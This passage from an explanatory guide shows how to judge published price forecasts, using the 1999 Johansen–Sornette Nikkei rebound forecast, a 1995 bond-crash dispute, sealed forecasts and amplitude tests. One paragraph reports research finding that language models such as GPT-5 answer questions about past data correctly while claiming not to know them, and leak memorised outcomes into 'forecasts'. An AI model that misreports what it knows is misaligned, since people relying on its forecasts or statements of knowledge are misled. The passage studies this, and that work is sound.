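# How to judge a published price forecast against later data

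## What a price-path forecast claims, and the Nikkei forecast of January 1999

A price forecast states what something will cost at a later date. Most forecasters give one price for one date. A path forecast gives a price at every step until that date, usually as a curve. When later prices match the curve, its makers often cite the match as evidence for the theory they used to draw it. Whether it is evidence depends a good deal on exactly what they committed to and how far the price might have moved anyway.

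The running example is a forecast for the Japanese stock market. The Nikkei 225, the benchmark average of 225 shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, closed at a record 38,915.87 on 29 December 1989 and had fallen 64% by the end of 1998. On 25 January 1999, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, physicists at the University of California, Los Angeles, forecast in the preprint *Financial "Anti-Bubbles"* that the index would turn and rise. By their later account, they predicted that the Nikkei would recover from its January low to about 20,500 a year later. That low was the close of 5 January, which The Independent gave as 13,232.74.

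### The verdict, and what it rests on

In February 2000 the two authors reported that the index had risen by about 49.5%, and they judged the prediction a success. The figure is correct. CNNfn (2000) reported a close of 19,763.13 on 4 February, down 23.29 points, so the previous close was 19,786.42, which is 49.5% above 13,232.74.

The percentage depends on the start and end dates. The period from 5 January 1999 to 3 February 2000 is thirteen months, not twelve. CNNfn's *Asia gains on tech rally* (2000) reports that the index closed at 19,008.01 on 20 January 2000, five days short of a year after the posting. That was 43.6% above the January 1999 low. Johansen and Sornette, however, fitted their curve to prices up to 31 December 1998. The Japan Times' *Nikkei ends on high up 37 for year* (1999) gives a 1999 close of 18,934.34, up 5,092.17 points on the year, so the index ended 1998 at 13,842.17.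 From that level, the rise to 3 February 2000 was 42.9%.

The target is similarly imprecise. A move to 20,500 is a rise of 55% from the January low and 48% from the end of 1998, and people usually retell the forecast as "50%". *Bear market to return with a vengeance, says physicist*, an article on Risk.net, described it as a rebound of 50% over the remainder of 1999. By that wording the forecast fell short, since the index ended the year 43% above its January low. Neither 20,500 nor 50% appears in the text of the preprint. The authors printed a curve and wrote in the caption that the Nikkei "should increase as the year 2000 is approached".

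The authors later described the index as standing at a 14-year low in January 1999, but it was slightly above its low by then. The Japan Times' *Nikkei briefly hits new low since bubble* (2001) puts the lowest close since the bubble at 12,879.97, on 9 October 1998. That was three and a half months before the forecast was posted, and within the data to which the authors had fitted their curve.

Two physicists had publicly predicted that the Nikkei would rise, and by any of these measures it rose by more than a third, after falling 9.3% in 1998, so the forecast was not a failure. They also had some confidence in it. In *Market Fluctuations II*, a review from September 1999, Sornette, Stauffer and Takayasu compared the curve with prices up to 21 September and found that it had captured the change of regime. They joked that one of them would not survive a fall in the Nikkei, because another had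 invested in Japan because of the prediction.

### What the curve describes

The curve is a log-periodic power law, or LPPL. In its simplest form it reads:

log price = A + Bτ^α + Cτ^α cos(ω ln τ + φ)

Here τ is the time in years since a critical date, which for the Nikkei is the peak at the end of 1989. A is the log price at that peak. The term with B is a decline that starts steeply and slows down. With the values Johansen and Sornette obtained from the first two and a half years of prices, it lowers the log price by 0.54 in the first year and 0.21 in the second. The term with C adds a wave in which each swing lasts longer than the one before by a constant factor, about 3.6 for the Nikkei. If one crest comes six months after the peak, the next two come about 22 months and six and a half years after the peak.

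The simple formula has seven adjustable numbers: A, B, C, α, ω, φ and the critical date. In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, Sornette and Johansen use the same seven for bubbles before a crash, with time running towards the critical date instead of away from it.

Sornette and Zhou write in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* that the simple seven-parameter formula described the first three years of Japanese prices adequately, but that the full nine years required more terms. Johansen and Sornette had added these in two stages. A second version, with nine parameters, covered prices to mid-1995. A third, with eleven, covered the whole period to the end of 1998 and produced the forecast. The four extra parameters let the wave change its pace around 4.3 and 7.8 years after the peak, and they also damp the decline. With the published values, the underlying trend is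 almost flat by the ninth year, so the predicted rise of 1999 has to come from the wave.

Seven or eight of the eleven parameters were free in that last fit, depending on which of the authors' descriptions is right. They held three (α, ω and the critical date) at their values from the previous fit. They list five readjusted parameters in the text but only four in the figure caption. Neither list includes A, B and C, which must also get their values from the data. The three fixed values came from an earlier part of the same price series, so no part of the curve is independent of the Nikkei's own history.

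The longer formulas gave several solutions, and the authors chose the best one that met their criteria. They asked readers to take the specific form of the eleven-parameter version "with some caution", and wrote that its purpose was to describe the data well enough to make predictions. A curve this flexible can follow nine years of past prices closely and still be wrong about the tenth, so the close fit up to 1998 is weak evidence for the forecast, which has to be tested against prices after 1998.

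### The terms for measuring a forecast

Percentage changes are awkward because successive ones do not add up to the total change. A price that rises from 100 to 150 gains 50%, then loses 33% when it falls back to 100. The log change is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later price to the earlier one. Successive log changes do add up to the total, so the rise of +0.405 and the fall of −0.405 in this example sum to zero.

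The Nikkei in 1999 is a real example. The Independent's *Around the World's Markets* (1999) reported that the index closed at 13,921.06 on 2 March 1999, hardly different from the start of the year. By 5 July it had risen to 18,135.06, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Japan report points to recovery; stocks climb* (1999).

| Period | Nikkei at the end of it | Change | Log change |
|---|---|---|---|
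| End of 1998 to 2 March 1999 | 13,921.06 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| To 5 July 1999 | 18,135.06 | 30.3% | 0.264 |
| To 30 December 1999 | 18,934.34 | 4.4% | 0.043 |
| To 3 February 2000 | 19,786.42 | 4.5% | 0.044 |
| Whole period | 19,786.42 | 42.9% | 0.357 |

The log changes sum to the total in the bottom row. The percentages sum to 39.8, which is the wrong answer.

Volatility is the standard deviation of changes in the log of a price, usually stated per year. Suppose a coin toss each month moves the log of a price up or down by 0.06. The monthly volatility is 0.06. The yearly volatility is 0.06 times the square root of twelve, about 0.21, because the variances of independent changes add and the standard deviation is the square root of their sum.

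That coin-toss price is also a random walk, a series in which each change is independent of all earlier ones. Random walks often move further from their starting point than people expect. Nine heads and three tails in a year lift the price by 43%, and twelve tosses give nine or more heads about 7% of the time by chance alone. The idea that prices behave roughly like this goes back to Louis Bachelier's thesis of 1900. Sornette and colleagues point out that the direction of changes in a large market is close to unpredictable beyond a few minutes, but that large and small changes come in clusters, and that very large changes are more common than they would be under a bell curve. Big moves are therefore less surprising than a plain random walk suggests, which matters when testing a forecast against one.

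If price changes are independent and average zero, the best guess for any future date is today's price. This no-change forecast is the usual benchmark for prices, and a published forecast has to beat it to show any skill. For the Nikkei, it was 13,842 for every date after 1998. On the single date of 20 January 2000, the physicists' forecast of 20,500 easily beat this benchmark, with an error of 0.076 in log terms compared with 0.317.

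The forecast origin is the date of the last data the forecaster used, here 31 December 1998, and the horizon is the time from the origin to the date forecast. Prices used to fit or choose the model are in-sample. Prices that played no part in either are out-of-sample, and only these can test the model. Prices from the three weeks between the origin and the posting don't clearly belong to either group. They were not used in the fit, but the forecasters could see them before posting, and the 49.5% is measured from the lowest of them.

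### Several claims in one curve

A curve like the one for the Nikkei contains separate claims about the direction of the price change, its size, its date and the path prices take until then. It usually comes with a claim about the mechanism as well. Later data can support some of these claims and have no bearing on the others.

Direction is the easiest part of a price forecast to get right. A coin toss in January 1999 had an even chance of predicting it correctly. The size of the move is harder to predict. The forecast came close, with the index 7% below the predicted 20,500 on 20 January 2000.

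The size of a predicted rise means little without a date, however. The Japan Times reported that the Nikkei closed at 13,073.36 on 22 February 2001, lower than on the day from which its recovery was measured. A forecast of the same 50% rise over two years would therefore have been badly wrong. A 1999 forecast that the index would one day regain its 1989 record would have come true on 22 February 2024, as Arab News reported in *Nikkei average ends at all-time high above 39,000* (2024), but the forecaster would have earned little credit for it.

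The path is a separate claim from the direction, size and date. Nearly three quarters of the log change up to February 2000 occurred between 2 March and 5 July 1999. A curve that stayed flat until October and then rose sharply to 20,500 would have had the same direction, size and date as one that rose in the spring, but it would have been badly wrong for most of the year. Johansen and Sornette reported that their curve had followed the index well along the way.

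Inferring the mechanism behind a price path takes a long chain of reasoning. Johansen and Sornette attributed the Nikkei's decline to herding, in which traders imitate one another's pessimism. They pictured the log price as a walker on a ladder. Some steps lead only down, and the walker can never climb back above them; on other steps it can go either way. Such a walk produces log-periodic waves. In the rival account, traders act independently, their orders add up to noise, and the log price follows a random walk.

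The ladder explains why there might be waves, but it does not give the height or date of the wave due in 1999. Those came from fitting the eleven-parameter formula, which has a different source, an expansion that physicists use for phase transitions. An index near 20,500 on schedule is therefore much stronger evidence for the formula than for the herding.

Newspapers gave other explanations for the rise. When the Nikkei jumped 3.59% to 17,300.61 on 6 May 1999, The Japan Times' *Nikkei surges to 17300 on new stimulus hopes* (1999) credited expectations of government spending. In July the Honolulu Star-Bulletin cited a central bank survey showing growing confidence among manufacturers, and in December The Japan Times cited Wall Street and foreign buyers. Reporters routinely offer reasons for market moves, so these explanations deserve some suspicion too. But they compete with herding as explanations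 of the same rise, and closing prices alone cannot show which is right.

The authors did propose a way to test the mechanism. In their model, the unusually large stretching factor of the Nikkei's waves means that optimism was strong during the decline. They cited a survey by Robert Shiller and colleagues which, as they read it, found Japanese investors more hopeful about their own falling market than about the rising American one. Unlike the level of the index in February 2000, the survey bears directly on the mechanism, whatever its merits.

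The first step in judging a forecast is to fix the claim, including its starting level, its date and what would count as a miss, because the Nikkei figures show how easily "about 50% in a year" can shift afterwards. The next is to compare the size of the move, and then its path, with what chance would produce. Neither test accounts for other forecasts by the same people, so it is also necessary to look for unpublicised ones. Revised curves and later explanations need judging after that, since either can make a miss look like a hit. It makes sense to ask how much a success should raise confidence in the model only after these checks. Johansen and Sornette answered that question with a Bayesian calculation.

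## Establishing what was forecast, when, and what would count as a miss

Johansen and Sornette published their Nikkei forecast as a curve, and retellings of it differ because others had to read the numbers off the plot. A forecaster can prevent most of these differences by writing down a few facts on the day of publication. A stranger should be able to check the forecast from that record alone.

### What the record should contain

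Nine entries are enough for most price forecasts. The table shows what they might have looked like for a Nikkei forecast. The origin and publication date are real, and 20,500 is the target the authors gave later. The other entries are illustrations.

| Entry | Possible wording for the Nikkei forecast |
|---|---|
| Series and data version | Nikkei 225, daily close in yen, as first published |
| Forecast origin | 31 December 1998 |
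| Publication date | 25 January 1999 |
| Horizon | Just under 13 months, to 20 January 2000 |
| Central path | A level for the end of each month, then 20,500 on the final date |
| Stated uncertainty | A 90% range around each level |
| Conditions | None |
| Pass mark | Success if the final close is within 10% of 20,500, failure otherwise |
| Date of judgement | 21 January 2000 |

A pass mark is a rule for sorting outcomes into successes and failures, and the forecaster has to set it before anyone knows the outcome. Small differences in the rule can change the verdict. A margin of 10% around a forecast of 20,500 runs from 18,450 to 22,550, so the Nikkei's close of 19,008 on 20 January 2000 is a success. A margin of 5% starts at 19,475, so the same close is a miss. Two weeks later the index stood at 19,786 and would have passed under either margin. Both margins are reasonable, but someone who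 already knows the closing prices can't choose between them fairly.

The date of judgement also matters, because without one a forecaster can wait for a day when the price fits the forecast. Nothing suggests that Johansen and Sornette did this.

Identifying the forecast series requires knowing its currency and what it includes, as well as its name. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) listed gold, oil, palladium and platinum futures in Swiss francs, although the exchanges quote them in dollars. If gold rises 10% in dollars while the dollar loses 12% against the franc, gold falls about 3% in francs, so a forecast of a fall would be right in francs but wrong in dollars. Bond indices can cause a similar problem because some include interest payments and others only prices.

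Data providers also change past prices. When a company splits each share into four, providers divide all its earlier prices by four. A share that stood at 400 when someone forecast 500 now appears in the database at 100, so even a correct forecast looks far too high. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, undid such adjustments when they collected month-end share prices for a test of language models. For economic statistics, which agencies often revise, they used the first published value. The first published value is also a sensible default for judging forecasts, unless the record names a later version.

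A language model can draw on all its training data, so the date in the prompt is not the forecast origin. If someone asks a model trained on text up to 2024 to "forecast" the Nikkei for 1999, the answer may be in its training data. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later quarters covered by its training data, but only 40% for quarters after that data ended. Asking a model what it knows does not help much. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered 76% of their harder questions about past data correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. Telling it to answer as of a past date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% and left its accuracy almost unchanged.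 The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down and gets less news coverage afterwards, so people who draw their questions from the news write fewer about it. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time and found them largely inaccurate, though its simulated forecasts for past dates had been comparable to standard benchmarks. Later training data does not always make a model's forecasts more accurate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, studied models trained on share returns instead of text, and in 18 of 20 American comparisons the later data made the forecasts less accurate. They still treat such forecasts as a breach of the rule against using later information, and they recommend recording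 the input date and the training cutoff separately.

### Forecasts that depend on something else

A conditional forecast takes the later values of other quantities as given. Suppose a forecaster's model has the log price of wheat moving half as much as the log price of oil. In January oil costs $80 a barrel. The forecaster expects it to stay there and so predicts no change in wheat. By December oil costs $120, a log change of 0.405. Half of that is 0.203, so the model now gives a 22% rise in wheat. If wheat did rise 22%, the forecaster can feed in the oil prices month by month and draw a curve that matches the rise perfectly.

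The match is evidence that wheat prices follow oil prices in the way the model describes, but not that anyone could have predicted wheat prices in January, because nobody knew then what oil would cost in December. The January forecast, with oil at $80, missed the whole rise. On an unlabeled chart, the conditional curve looks like a very accurate forecast, which would mislead a reader who used such charts to trade wheat.

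The record should list every outside quantity in the model and state whether the forecaster will predict its value, hold it fixed, or fill it in later from the data. If any values come from later data, the forecast is conditional and needs a different benchmark. The no-change forecast for wheat doesn't use oil prices, so beating it proves little. A fairer benchmark is another simple model given the same oil prices, such as one in which wheat moves exactly in step with oil.

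Other conditions excuse the forecaster if they aren't met. A forecaster may predict a rise "if interest rates stay where they are" or "barring a major shock". If interest rates change, the first forecast lapses, and a judge should count it as neither a hit nor a miss. That is fair if anyone can check the condition. Whether a shock was "major" is much harder to check, and the forecaster will be tempted to claim there was one if prices don't rise.

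The Nikkei curve had no conditions of either kind. Once Johansen and Sornette had fitted the formula, its only input was the date.

### A quarrel over Japanese bonds

In 1995 a small group of physicists used the log-periodic formula to forecast a crash in Japanese government bonds. They did not publish the forecast, and in 2002 they were still arguing about when they had made it.

*Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, by Laloux, Potters and colleagues, first reported in 1998 that a log-periodic analysis had pointed to a crash at the end of May 1995. One co-author, Jean-Pierre Aguilar of the fund manager CFM, had bought $1,000,000 of put options in early May because of it. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when the market falls. According to the paper, the crash never came, and the fund avoided a loss only through "a delicate trading back".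 Another co-author, Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, had written an early paper on log-periodic crashes with Sornette and Johansen. They told the story because supporters of the method had publicised a winning bet on the market fall of October 1997 but left this one out. Their evidence for the date was a footnote citing a private communication from Sornette in May 1995.

Johansen disputed nearly all of this in 2002 in *Comment on "Are financial crashes predictable?"*. Johansen wrote that he had done the analysis personally, in July 1995, not May, and that it pointed to a possible crash around 19 August. Bond prices peaked on 16 August and had fallen 15.2% by 4 October.

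The critics, Laloux, Potters and colleagues, then looked up their trades. In *Reply to Johansen's comment*, they conceded that the buying had started on 13 July and that the forecast had been for August, but still maintained that they had first heard the forecast in May. Johansen answered in *Remarks on reply to Johansen's comment* that this was impossible, because the data in the analysis did not start before June.

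If the data began in June and the fund was already trading on the forecast by 13 July, the analysis behind the first trades used at most six weeks of prices. That is about thirty closing prices, which is few for a formula with seven adjustable numbers. Perhaps there was an earlier analysis in May with other data, or someone misremembered. A dated record from 1995 would have settled the question. Instead, the wrong month stayed in print for about three years, and anyone who checked the forecast against the bond market around May 1995 would have checked the wrong period.

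The two sides also disagreed about whether the forecast came true. The timing looks good, since the peak came three days before the date Johansen gave, although the exact day rests on Johansen's own account seven years later. The size is harder to judge. Johansen admitted that a fall spread over 35 trading days was too slow for a conventional crash, but argued that it was abnormally large for bonds. The argument used a measure that ignores any rebound of up to 2% on the way down, which makes the largest fall in the episode 9.5%, not 15.2%. Johansen compared this fall with the 237 falls in Japanese bonds between 1992 and early 1999 and found that it was larger than a standard curve for such falls would predict.

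Laloux and colleagues replied that no convincing theory supports that curve. Other researchers had found that very large price changes are more common than it implies, and by their figures the fall of 1995 would not stand out. Johansen objected that those researchers had measured returns over fixed periods rather than whole falls, which makes the results hard to compare. But by Johansen's own count, 11 of the 237 falls lay off the curve, or about one every eight months, so a fall of that kind in the weeks after a forecast is not very surprising.

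More importantly, Johansen and Sornette published this way of identifying abnormal falls several years after 1995, so it could not have been the test for a forecast made in July of that year. Both sides agree on the facts here, but the word "crash" left the standard for success open. The forecast would count as a success if the physicists had written "a fall of 10% within two months of the peak", and as a failure if they had written "a sudden crash".

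The fund's profit and loss did not help either. Johansen pointed out that the fund had lost no money and that the experiment had counted as a partial success at the time, but his source was another private communication from Sornette. His comment also gives the bond prices as 3.96 and 3.36 without naming the bond, the contract or the unit, though bond prices are normally quoted per 100 of face value. Anyone checking the 15.2% today would first have to work out which series it came from.

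Johansen also pointed out that in the log-periodic theory a crash is likely near the critical date but never certain, so a single August without a crash would not refute the theory. The same argument can be made for many forecasts, but it is reasonable only if the forecaster states the probability in advance. A forecast that prices "might crash" is compatible with any outcome, but one that gives a crash a 70% probability can at least be scored alongside similar forecasts.

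### How to seal a forecast

The physicists may have had good reasons not to publish in 1995. A fund that announces its trades beforehand gives other traders a chance to profit at its expense, and a public forecast of a crash may itself move prices. A forecaster can avoid both problems and still prove when the forecast was made by sealing it with a hash function, which turns any computer file into a short string of characters called its digital fingerprint.

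1. Write the whole record in one file, including the pass mark. If the text is short, add a line of random characters. Otherwise a curious reader could run guesses such as "20,500" through the same function until one of them matched.
2. Compute the fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, gives 64 characters for a file of any length. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and the string does not reveal the text.
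3. Publish the fingerprint, and the date on which the file will follow, in a place where someone else records the time. A newspaper will do, or a preprint server that keeps old versions.
4. Publish the unchanged file on the promised date. Anyone can then compute its fingerprint and compare it with the old one.

If the two fingerprints match, the forecaster had the text by the date of the timestamp, but may have sealed other texts too. A forecaster could seal 1,024 files, one for every possible sequence of monthly rises and falls over ten months, and open only the one that turned out to be right. To an outsider, this would look like ten correct calls in a row. The remedy is to keep one public list of all the fingerprints and promise to open every file on it. Outsiders still have to trust that there is no second list, so sealing makes selective reporting harder but doesn't rule it out.

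A forecaster can also cheat with a single fingerprint if the hash function is weak. *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (Kelsey and Kohno, 2006) imagines a newspaper advertisement from early 2006 in which "Nostradamus" publishes the fingerprint of a set of predictions, including the closing price of every share in the S&P 500 on the last business day of the year. A few weeks after that day, Nostradamus releases a file with the right fingerprint. It begins with the exact closing prices and continues with rambling prophecies about events still to come.

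Kelsey and Kohno showed that a forecaster can match a fingerprint published in advance without any foresight. The method requires a hash function weak enough that the forecaster can find different texts with the same fingerprint many times over. The forecaster publishes a fingerprint, waits for the prices, writes them into the file, and then adds an ending that gives the whole file the published fingerprint. In their example, the ending consisted of rambling prophecies and the function was MD5, for which other researchers had already found texts with matching fingerprints. The defence is to use a stronger function, and a judge should also be wary of a sealed forecast padded with irrelevant text.

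### The Financial Bubble Experiment

On 2 November 2009 Sornette, by then a professor at ETH Zurich, began the Financial Bubble Experiment, a public test of the log-periodic method using sealed forecasts. It tested whether researchers can diagnose a bubble before it ends, and whether they can bracket the date of its end more reliably than by chance. Sornette and colleagues said they made the forecasts in advance because researchers are "constantly tweaking their procedures" and can therefore make almost any test on past data come out well.

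The group announced that they would open the forecasts on 3 May 2010. They searched thousands of price series for bubbles, and when they were confident of one, they described it in a document and published only the document's fingerprint. They listed the fingerprints in a master document on a public preprint server. Each new version of the master document repeated all the earlier fingerprints, so they could not quietly drop a forecast. They promised to reveal every case, "be they successful or not", and stated that they were running no similar experiment elsewhere. In 2009 they gave each document an MD5 fingerprint and two more from stronger functions, so the Kelsey–Kohno attack was not a practical worry.

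To estimate when a bubble would end, the group fitted the seven-parameter formula to many stretches of the same price series, with different start and end dates. Each fit gave a critical date. The middle 90% of those dates formed the outer forecast window, and the middle 60% formed a narrower one.

The group published fingerprints of its forecast documents for Brazilian shares, a bond index and gold on 2 November 2009, and added one for cotton on 23 December. The bond index covered non-financial companies in the euro area and included interest payments. When the group opened the documents, it used prices up to 27 April 2010 to judge the forecasts by the largest fall since the forecast, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate.

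| Market | 90% window | Largest fall | Share of rising days | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 19 Oct to 17 Dec 2009 | 11% in 30 days, about two weeks after the window | Peaked in the window, then fell | Dropped to near zero in the window |
| Corporate bonds | 11 Oct 2009 to 9 Feb 2010 | 0.7% in 13 days | Declined around the window | Dropped to near zero just before the window |
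| Gold | 13 Oct 2009 to 7 Sep 2010 | 13% in 68 days, in the window | Peaked in the window, then fell | Turned negative in the window |
| Cotton | 5 Dec 2009 to 9 Apr 2010 | 12% in 32 days, starting in the window | Declined in the window | No change |

Gold is the only one of the four for which all the measures give the same result. For Brazil, the group concluded from the rising days and the growth rate that the bubble had ended inside the window, although the fall in prices, which is what most people would look for, came too late. Cotton's price fell on schedule but then recovered almost to its earlier trend, and its growth rate showed no break. The group called this a partial success or a failure because they judged that the bubble was still growing.

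The bond forecast missed. The index rose by about 20% a year until September 2009 and by 9.1% a year after that, so the change came one to two months before publication. The group concluded that there had been a bubble but that it had ended before they announced it. The evidence for a bubble had been weak from the start, since the formula met their criteria on 11 of the 619 stretches of bond prices they tried, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazil and 118 of 417 for gold.

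All four windows opened before the group published the fingerprint, so part of each was already in the past and could not be a forecast. The window for gold was nearly eleven months long, and the group judged it with four months still to run. In a window that long, the gold price was very likely to make some move that looked like a change of trend.

The master document did not define the end of a bubble precisely enough to settle these cases. The end could be a crash or a "less-dramatic leveling off", which describes a great many price charts. In the May 2010 version, the authors described their main goal as timestamping the forecasts while they continued to search for "adequate measures" of the forecasts' quality. This search was reasonable and they were open about it, but they were choosing the measures while looking at the results.

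The public verdict was more generous than the group's own analysis. ETH Zurich's press release, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), said that all four markets had shown a "regime shift" either within the window or shortly before it. That wording turns the bond forecast from a miss into something close to a hit. Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* repeated the claim, but also reported that Silvio Borner, an economist at the University of Basel, thought Sornette might have gone too far in interpreting the results. The release also dated the first three forecasts to 23 November, which is three weeks too late, but the timestamps show the right date.

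With only four forecasts, the definition of success can change the conclusion. Suppose each window had a 90% chance of containing the end of the bubble, and the four markets were independent. Three hits or fewer would then happen about 34% of the time, so that result would be no cause for concern. Two hits or fewer would happen only about 5% of the time, which would start to suggest that the windows were too narrow. Brazil and gold were hits. Whether there was a third depends on cotton, which the group could not classify.

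The group sealed another seven diagnoses in May 2010, four of them with windows. All four of the 90% windows had opened by 28 May, but the independent timestamp is from 31 May. Later that year the group sealed a much larger set of 27 assets, 25 of them with windows. Unlike four windows, 25 are enough for a useful comparison between the share of hits and the stated 90%. The seal proves that the group wrote down the windows in advance, but it doesn't define a hit, so two judges could count different numbers of hits from the same 25 windows.

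One more line in each sealed document would have been enough to define success, for example as a fall of at least 10% that starts inside the 90% window. By that rule, the forecasts for gold and cotton succeed and those for Brazil and the bonds fail. The group also counted two successes out of four, but only one of them is the same. A better rule would scale the required fall to each market's volatility, because a 10% fall is far more extreme for corporate bonds than for cotton.

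## Testing the size of the move against what chance would give

To judge whether a forecaster deserves credit for predicting a 43% rise in a share index, or a 10% fall in bonds or cotton, a reader needs a benchmark forecast that requires no skill and an estimate of volatility, meaning how widely prices scatter around that benchmark.

### Choosing the benchmark

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) notes that no method can beat the no-change forecast on a true random walk except by luck, and that a large enough dataset should reveal the luck. One year of the Nikkei is a very small dataset. The paper counts stock market data among the series that come close to random walks, and says complex methods often improve on the no-change forecast by only a small percentage. It also criticizes papers at leading machine-learning conferences, including some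 prize-winners, for using unsuitable benchmarks. Other papers offer only plots of forecasts against outcomes for a handful of series as proof, with no simple benchmark.

In the classic study, *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983), Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading economic models of the dollar's exchange rates at horizons of up to a year. None reliably beat the no-change forecast, which uses only today's rate, even though the models had an unfair advantage. Their forecasts were conditional, meaning that Meese and Rogoff gave the models the actual later values of quantities such as interest rates and money supplies.

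A forecast of no change is a poor benchmark for prices with a strong seasonal pattern. The price of strawberries in January is a bad forecast of the price in June, and a forecaster who beats it may know only that strawberries are cheaper in summer. Last June's price would be a fairer benchmark.

Some prices also drift upwards or downwards over many years. Shares tend to rise because investors expect a return for holding them, so a forecaster who predicts a modest rise every year will usually be right without special insight. The drift is hard to estimate, however. From its peak at the end of 1989 to the end of 1998, the log of the Nikkei fell by 1.034, or 0.115 a year. If the yearly volatility is 25%, the standard error of a nine-year average is 0.25 divided by the square root of nine, about 0.083, so the estimated drift is less than one and a half standard errors from zero. The estimate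 also depends heavily on the starting date, and starting from a record high gives the most pessimistic result. A benchmark that continued this decline would have put the Nikkei at about 12,670 in January 2000. Any forecast of a rise would have looked better against that benchmark than against one of no change.

Futures prices for shares contain almost no separate forecast, so they add little as a benchmark, even though traders stake money on them. A futures contract fixes a price today for a purchase at a later date, but a trader can also buy the shares now and hold them. The futures price can therefore differ from today's price only by about the interest the trader pays minus the dividends the trader receives. Japanese interest rates were close to zero in 1999, so a one-year futures price would have been close to the no-change forecast.

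Central banks have often used oil futures as forecasts because commodity futures could in principle contain more information, as storage is costly and supplies vary. But Ron Alquist and Lutz Kilian found in *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (2010) that futures prices tended to predict the price of oil less accurately than a forecast of no change. A forecaster who beats oil futures may therefore still be less accurate than a no-change forecast, and should report that comparison as well.

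The last common benchmark is the average of a survey of forecasters. Averaging cancels some individual errors, and a survey also records what informed people believed at the time, which matters when a forecaster claims to have seen something others missed. Johansen and Sornette made this claim in *Evaluation of the quantitative prediction of a trend reversal*. They cited an October 1998 Reuters poll of thirty economists, in which only two predicted growth for the fiscal year 1998–99 and the forecast for the following year was 0.1% growth. They also quoted the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in the Financial Times five days before their forecast that Japan was "heading for the edge of the cliff".

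These forecasts were for the Japanese economy, though, not for the Nikkei. Share prices depend on expectations, so the gloom had probably already lowered them. An economist could have expected almost no growth in 1999 and still thought shares were cheap. The right benchmark would be a survey of Nikkei forecasts, and the two physicists did not cite one.

They also wrote that the market was still declining when they issued the prediction, but the closing prices do not support this. The Independent reported that the Nikkei closed at 14,208.8 on 25 January 1999, the day of the posting, amid growing optimism about Japan's banks. That was 7.4% above the low of 5 January and 2.6% above the last price in the fit. A small recovery had begun, although it could easily have failed.

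For the Nikkei, the most defensible benchmark is that the index stays at its level on the publication date. This requires no estimate of drift, and measuring from that date avoids crediting the forecasters with a rise that anyone could already see when they published.

### The amplitude test

An amplitude test divides the actual price change by the predicted change. Both changes must start from the same base date and are best expressed as log changes. A ratio of 1 is a perfect result, a ratio between 0 and 1 means the price moved in the predicted direction but less far, and a negative ratio means it moved in the opposite direction.

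A rise from the January low to 20,500 is a log change of 0.438. By 3 February 2000, when Johansen and Sornette wrote their evaluation, the actual log change was 0.402, or 0.92 of the forecast. This ratio, though impressive for a one-year share forecast, depends on two dates that the forecasters picked afterwards.

The obvious alternative end date to 3 February 2000 is 25 January 2000, exactly a year after publication. CNNfn's *Techs boost Asian markets* (2000) reported a close of 19,111.19 on 26 January, up 215 points, so the index had closed at about 18,896 the day before. The table combines these two end dates with three possible base dates.

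| Base date | Nikkei | Predicted log change | Actual, to 25 Jan 2000 | Ratio | Actual, to 3 Feb 2000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 1998, end of the fitted data | 13,842.17 | 0.393 | 0.311 | 0.79 | 0.357 | 0.91 |
| 5 Jan 1999, the January low | 13,232.74 | 0.438 | 0.356 | 0.81 | 0.402 | 0.92 |
| 25 Jan 1999, publication | 14,208.8 | 0.367 | 0.285 | 0.78 | 0.331 | 0.90 |

The base date matters much less than the end date. Changing the base date changes the ratio by at most 0.03, while moving the end date by nine days changes it by 0.11 or 0.12. Because the target is fixed at 20,500, the base date affects only the length of the predicted move, not the gap between the target and the closing price.

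The base date matters a great deal when a forecast is a percentage. A 50% rise gives a target of 20,763 if measured from the end of the fitted data, 19,849 from the January low, and 21,313 from the publication date. On 3 February 2000, the index was 0.3% below the lowest target and 7.2% below the highest. In their evaluation, Johansen and Sornette wrote that they had predicted a rise of about 50% "in the next 12 months". The Nikkei rose 33% in the twelve months after publication.

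The index rose 4.7% from 25 January to 3 February 2000. A rise of that size is not unusual, since a yearly volatility of 25% implies a standard deviation of about 4% over seven trading days. Johansen and Sornette's plot of the outcome ended on 28 January, when the index closed at 19,434.78 according to CNNfn's *Asian markets move ahead* (2000). That was 5.2% below 20,500, so the forecast still narrowly missed under a 5% margin. CNNfn reported that the index briefly passed 20,000 on 4 February, for the first time in two and a half years. Johansen and Sornette may just have written their evaluation when they had time, but a judge should still prefer the anniversary as the evaluation date, because it can be chosen without knowing the prices.

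The ratio of actual to predicted change doesn't show how large the error is. If a forecaster predicts a change of 0.01 and the price rises by 0.03, the ratio is 3, which looks terrible, but the error is trivial for a share index. It therefore helps to also divide the error by the volatility over the same horizon. A judge can estimate yearly volatility from the past year's daily log changes, using about 245 trading days to a year in Tokyo. The calculations below start with 25%, a round figure for a fairly volatile share index, and then vary it.

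On 25 January 2000 the physicists' forecast of 20,500 was off by 0.081 in log terms, or 0.33 yearly standard deviations. The benchmark, a forecast of no change from the publication date, was off by 0.285, or 1.14 standard deviations. With a volatility of 25%, even a forecaster who knew the exact centre of the range of possible outcomes for January 2000, but could not predict the scatter around it, would miss by more than 0.081 about three times in four. So either the curve predicted some of the movements that the benchmark treats as noise, as Johansen and Sornette believed, or part of its accuracy was luck.

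### An error of two per cent

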